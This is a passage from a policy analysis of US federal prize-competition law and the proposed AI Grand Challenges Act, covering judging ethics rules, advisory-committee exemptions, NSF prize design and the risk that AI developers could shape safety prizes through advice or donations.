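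Other ethics rules might prevent this. According to judging guidelines from HHS, the US health department, outside judges can have extra duties depending on how the government engages them. An agency can also choose stricter rules, as DARPA did by using government experts for its panel-judged stage.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to panels created "solely for the purpose of judging" a prize, so these panels do not have to meet in public. Agencies must still have guidelines to keep judges fairly balanced and transparent. The exemption would not cover a committee that also recommended topics or helped write the scoring rules.

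The prize law requires agencies to consult widely when choosing a topic and to publish the basis for selecting a winner. But it has no conflict-of-interest rule for outsiders who help write the criteria, even though these outsiders influence the result more than the judges do when the test is precise.

### The AI Grand Challenges Act

The AI Grand Challenges Act, a bill in Congress, would create a public prize programme that could cover AI safety. Senators Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced it in 2024, but it failed to advance in either chamber, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*. They reintroduced it in February 2026 with Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte.

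The US Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would direct the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, to award prizes of at least $1 million. It lists 16 prize categories, the last of which covers safety along with privacy, bias, interpretability and several other subjects. The NSF's director would have to run at least one cancer prize, worth at least $10 million to each winner, but would not have to run a safety prize.

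The director would choose the challenges, publish the measures of success and set the procedures for testing and judging. Before choosing them, the director would have to consult the White House science office and seek public input. Consulting NIST, DARPA or the National AI Advisory Committee about the choice would be optional, but the director would have to coordinate with the committee when setting up the programme. The sponsors' summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), makes all of this consultation sound compulsory.

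The bill would also let the director seek advice from companies that have run large technology prizes, including on how to test and judge entries. An AI developer with that experience could therefore help design a safety test, and its employees could serve as judges under the same conflict-of-interest rules as in existing law.

The sponsors of the AI Grand Challenges Act quoted no AI developers among its supporters in two announcements from Senator Cory Booker's office. The 2024 announcement, *Booker, Rounds, Heinrich Announce Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act*, quoted New Jersey's chief AI strategist, a former White House science adviser, and Ali Crawford of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre. The 2026 announcement, *Booker, Rounds, Heinrich, Lieu, and Obernolte Reintroduce Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act*, quoted only one outside supporter, Crawford.

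The sponsors say prizes are cost-effective because the government pays only for success, but the AI Cyber Challenge also paid $7 million to small businesses for their plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) found limited information on how effective federal prizes had been.

Donating prize money could give developers more leverage than a seat on a judging panel. The bill provides no funds, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, but it would let the NSF ask companies for contributions. The director could not consider donations when choosing winners. But if Congress provided little money and a developer offered $5 million for a prize on interpretability, the director might reasonably accept, even if independent checks of developers' safety claims were a higher priority. It is unclear whether choosing a topic because a donor will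 pay for it would count as "special consideration" under the existing law.
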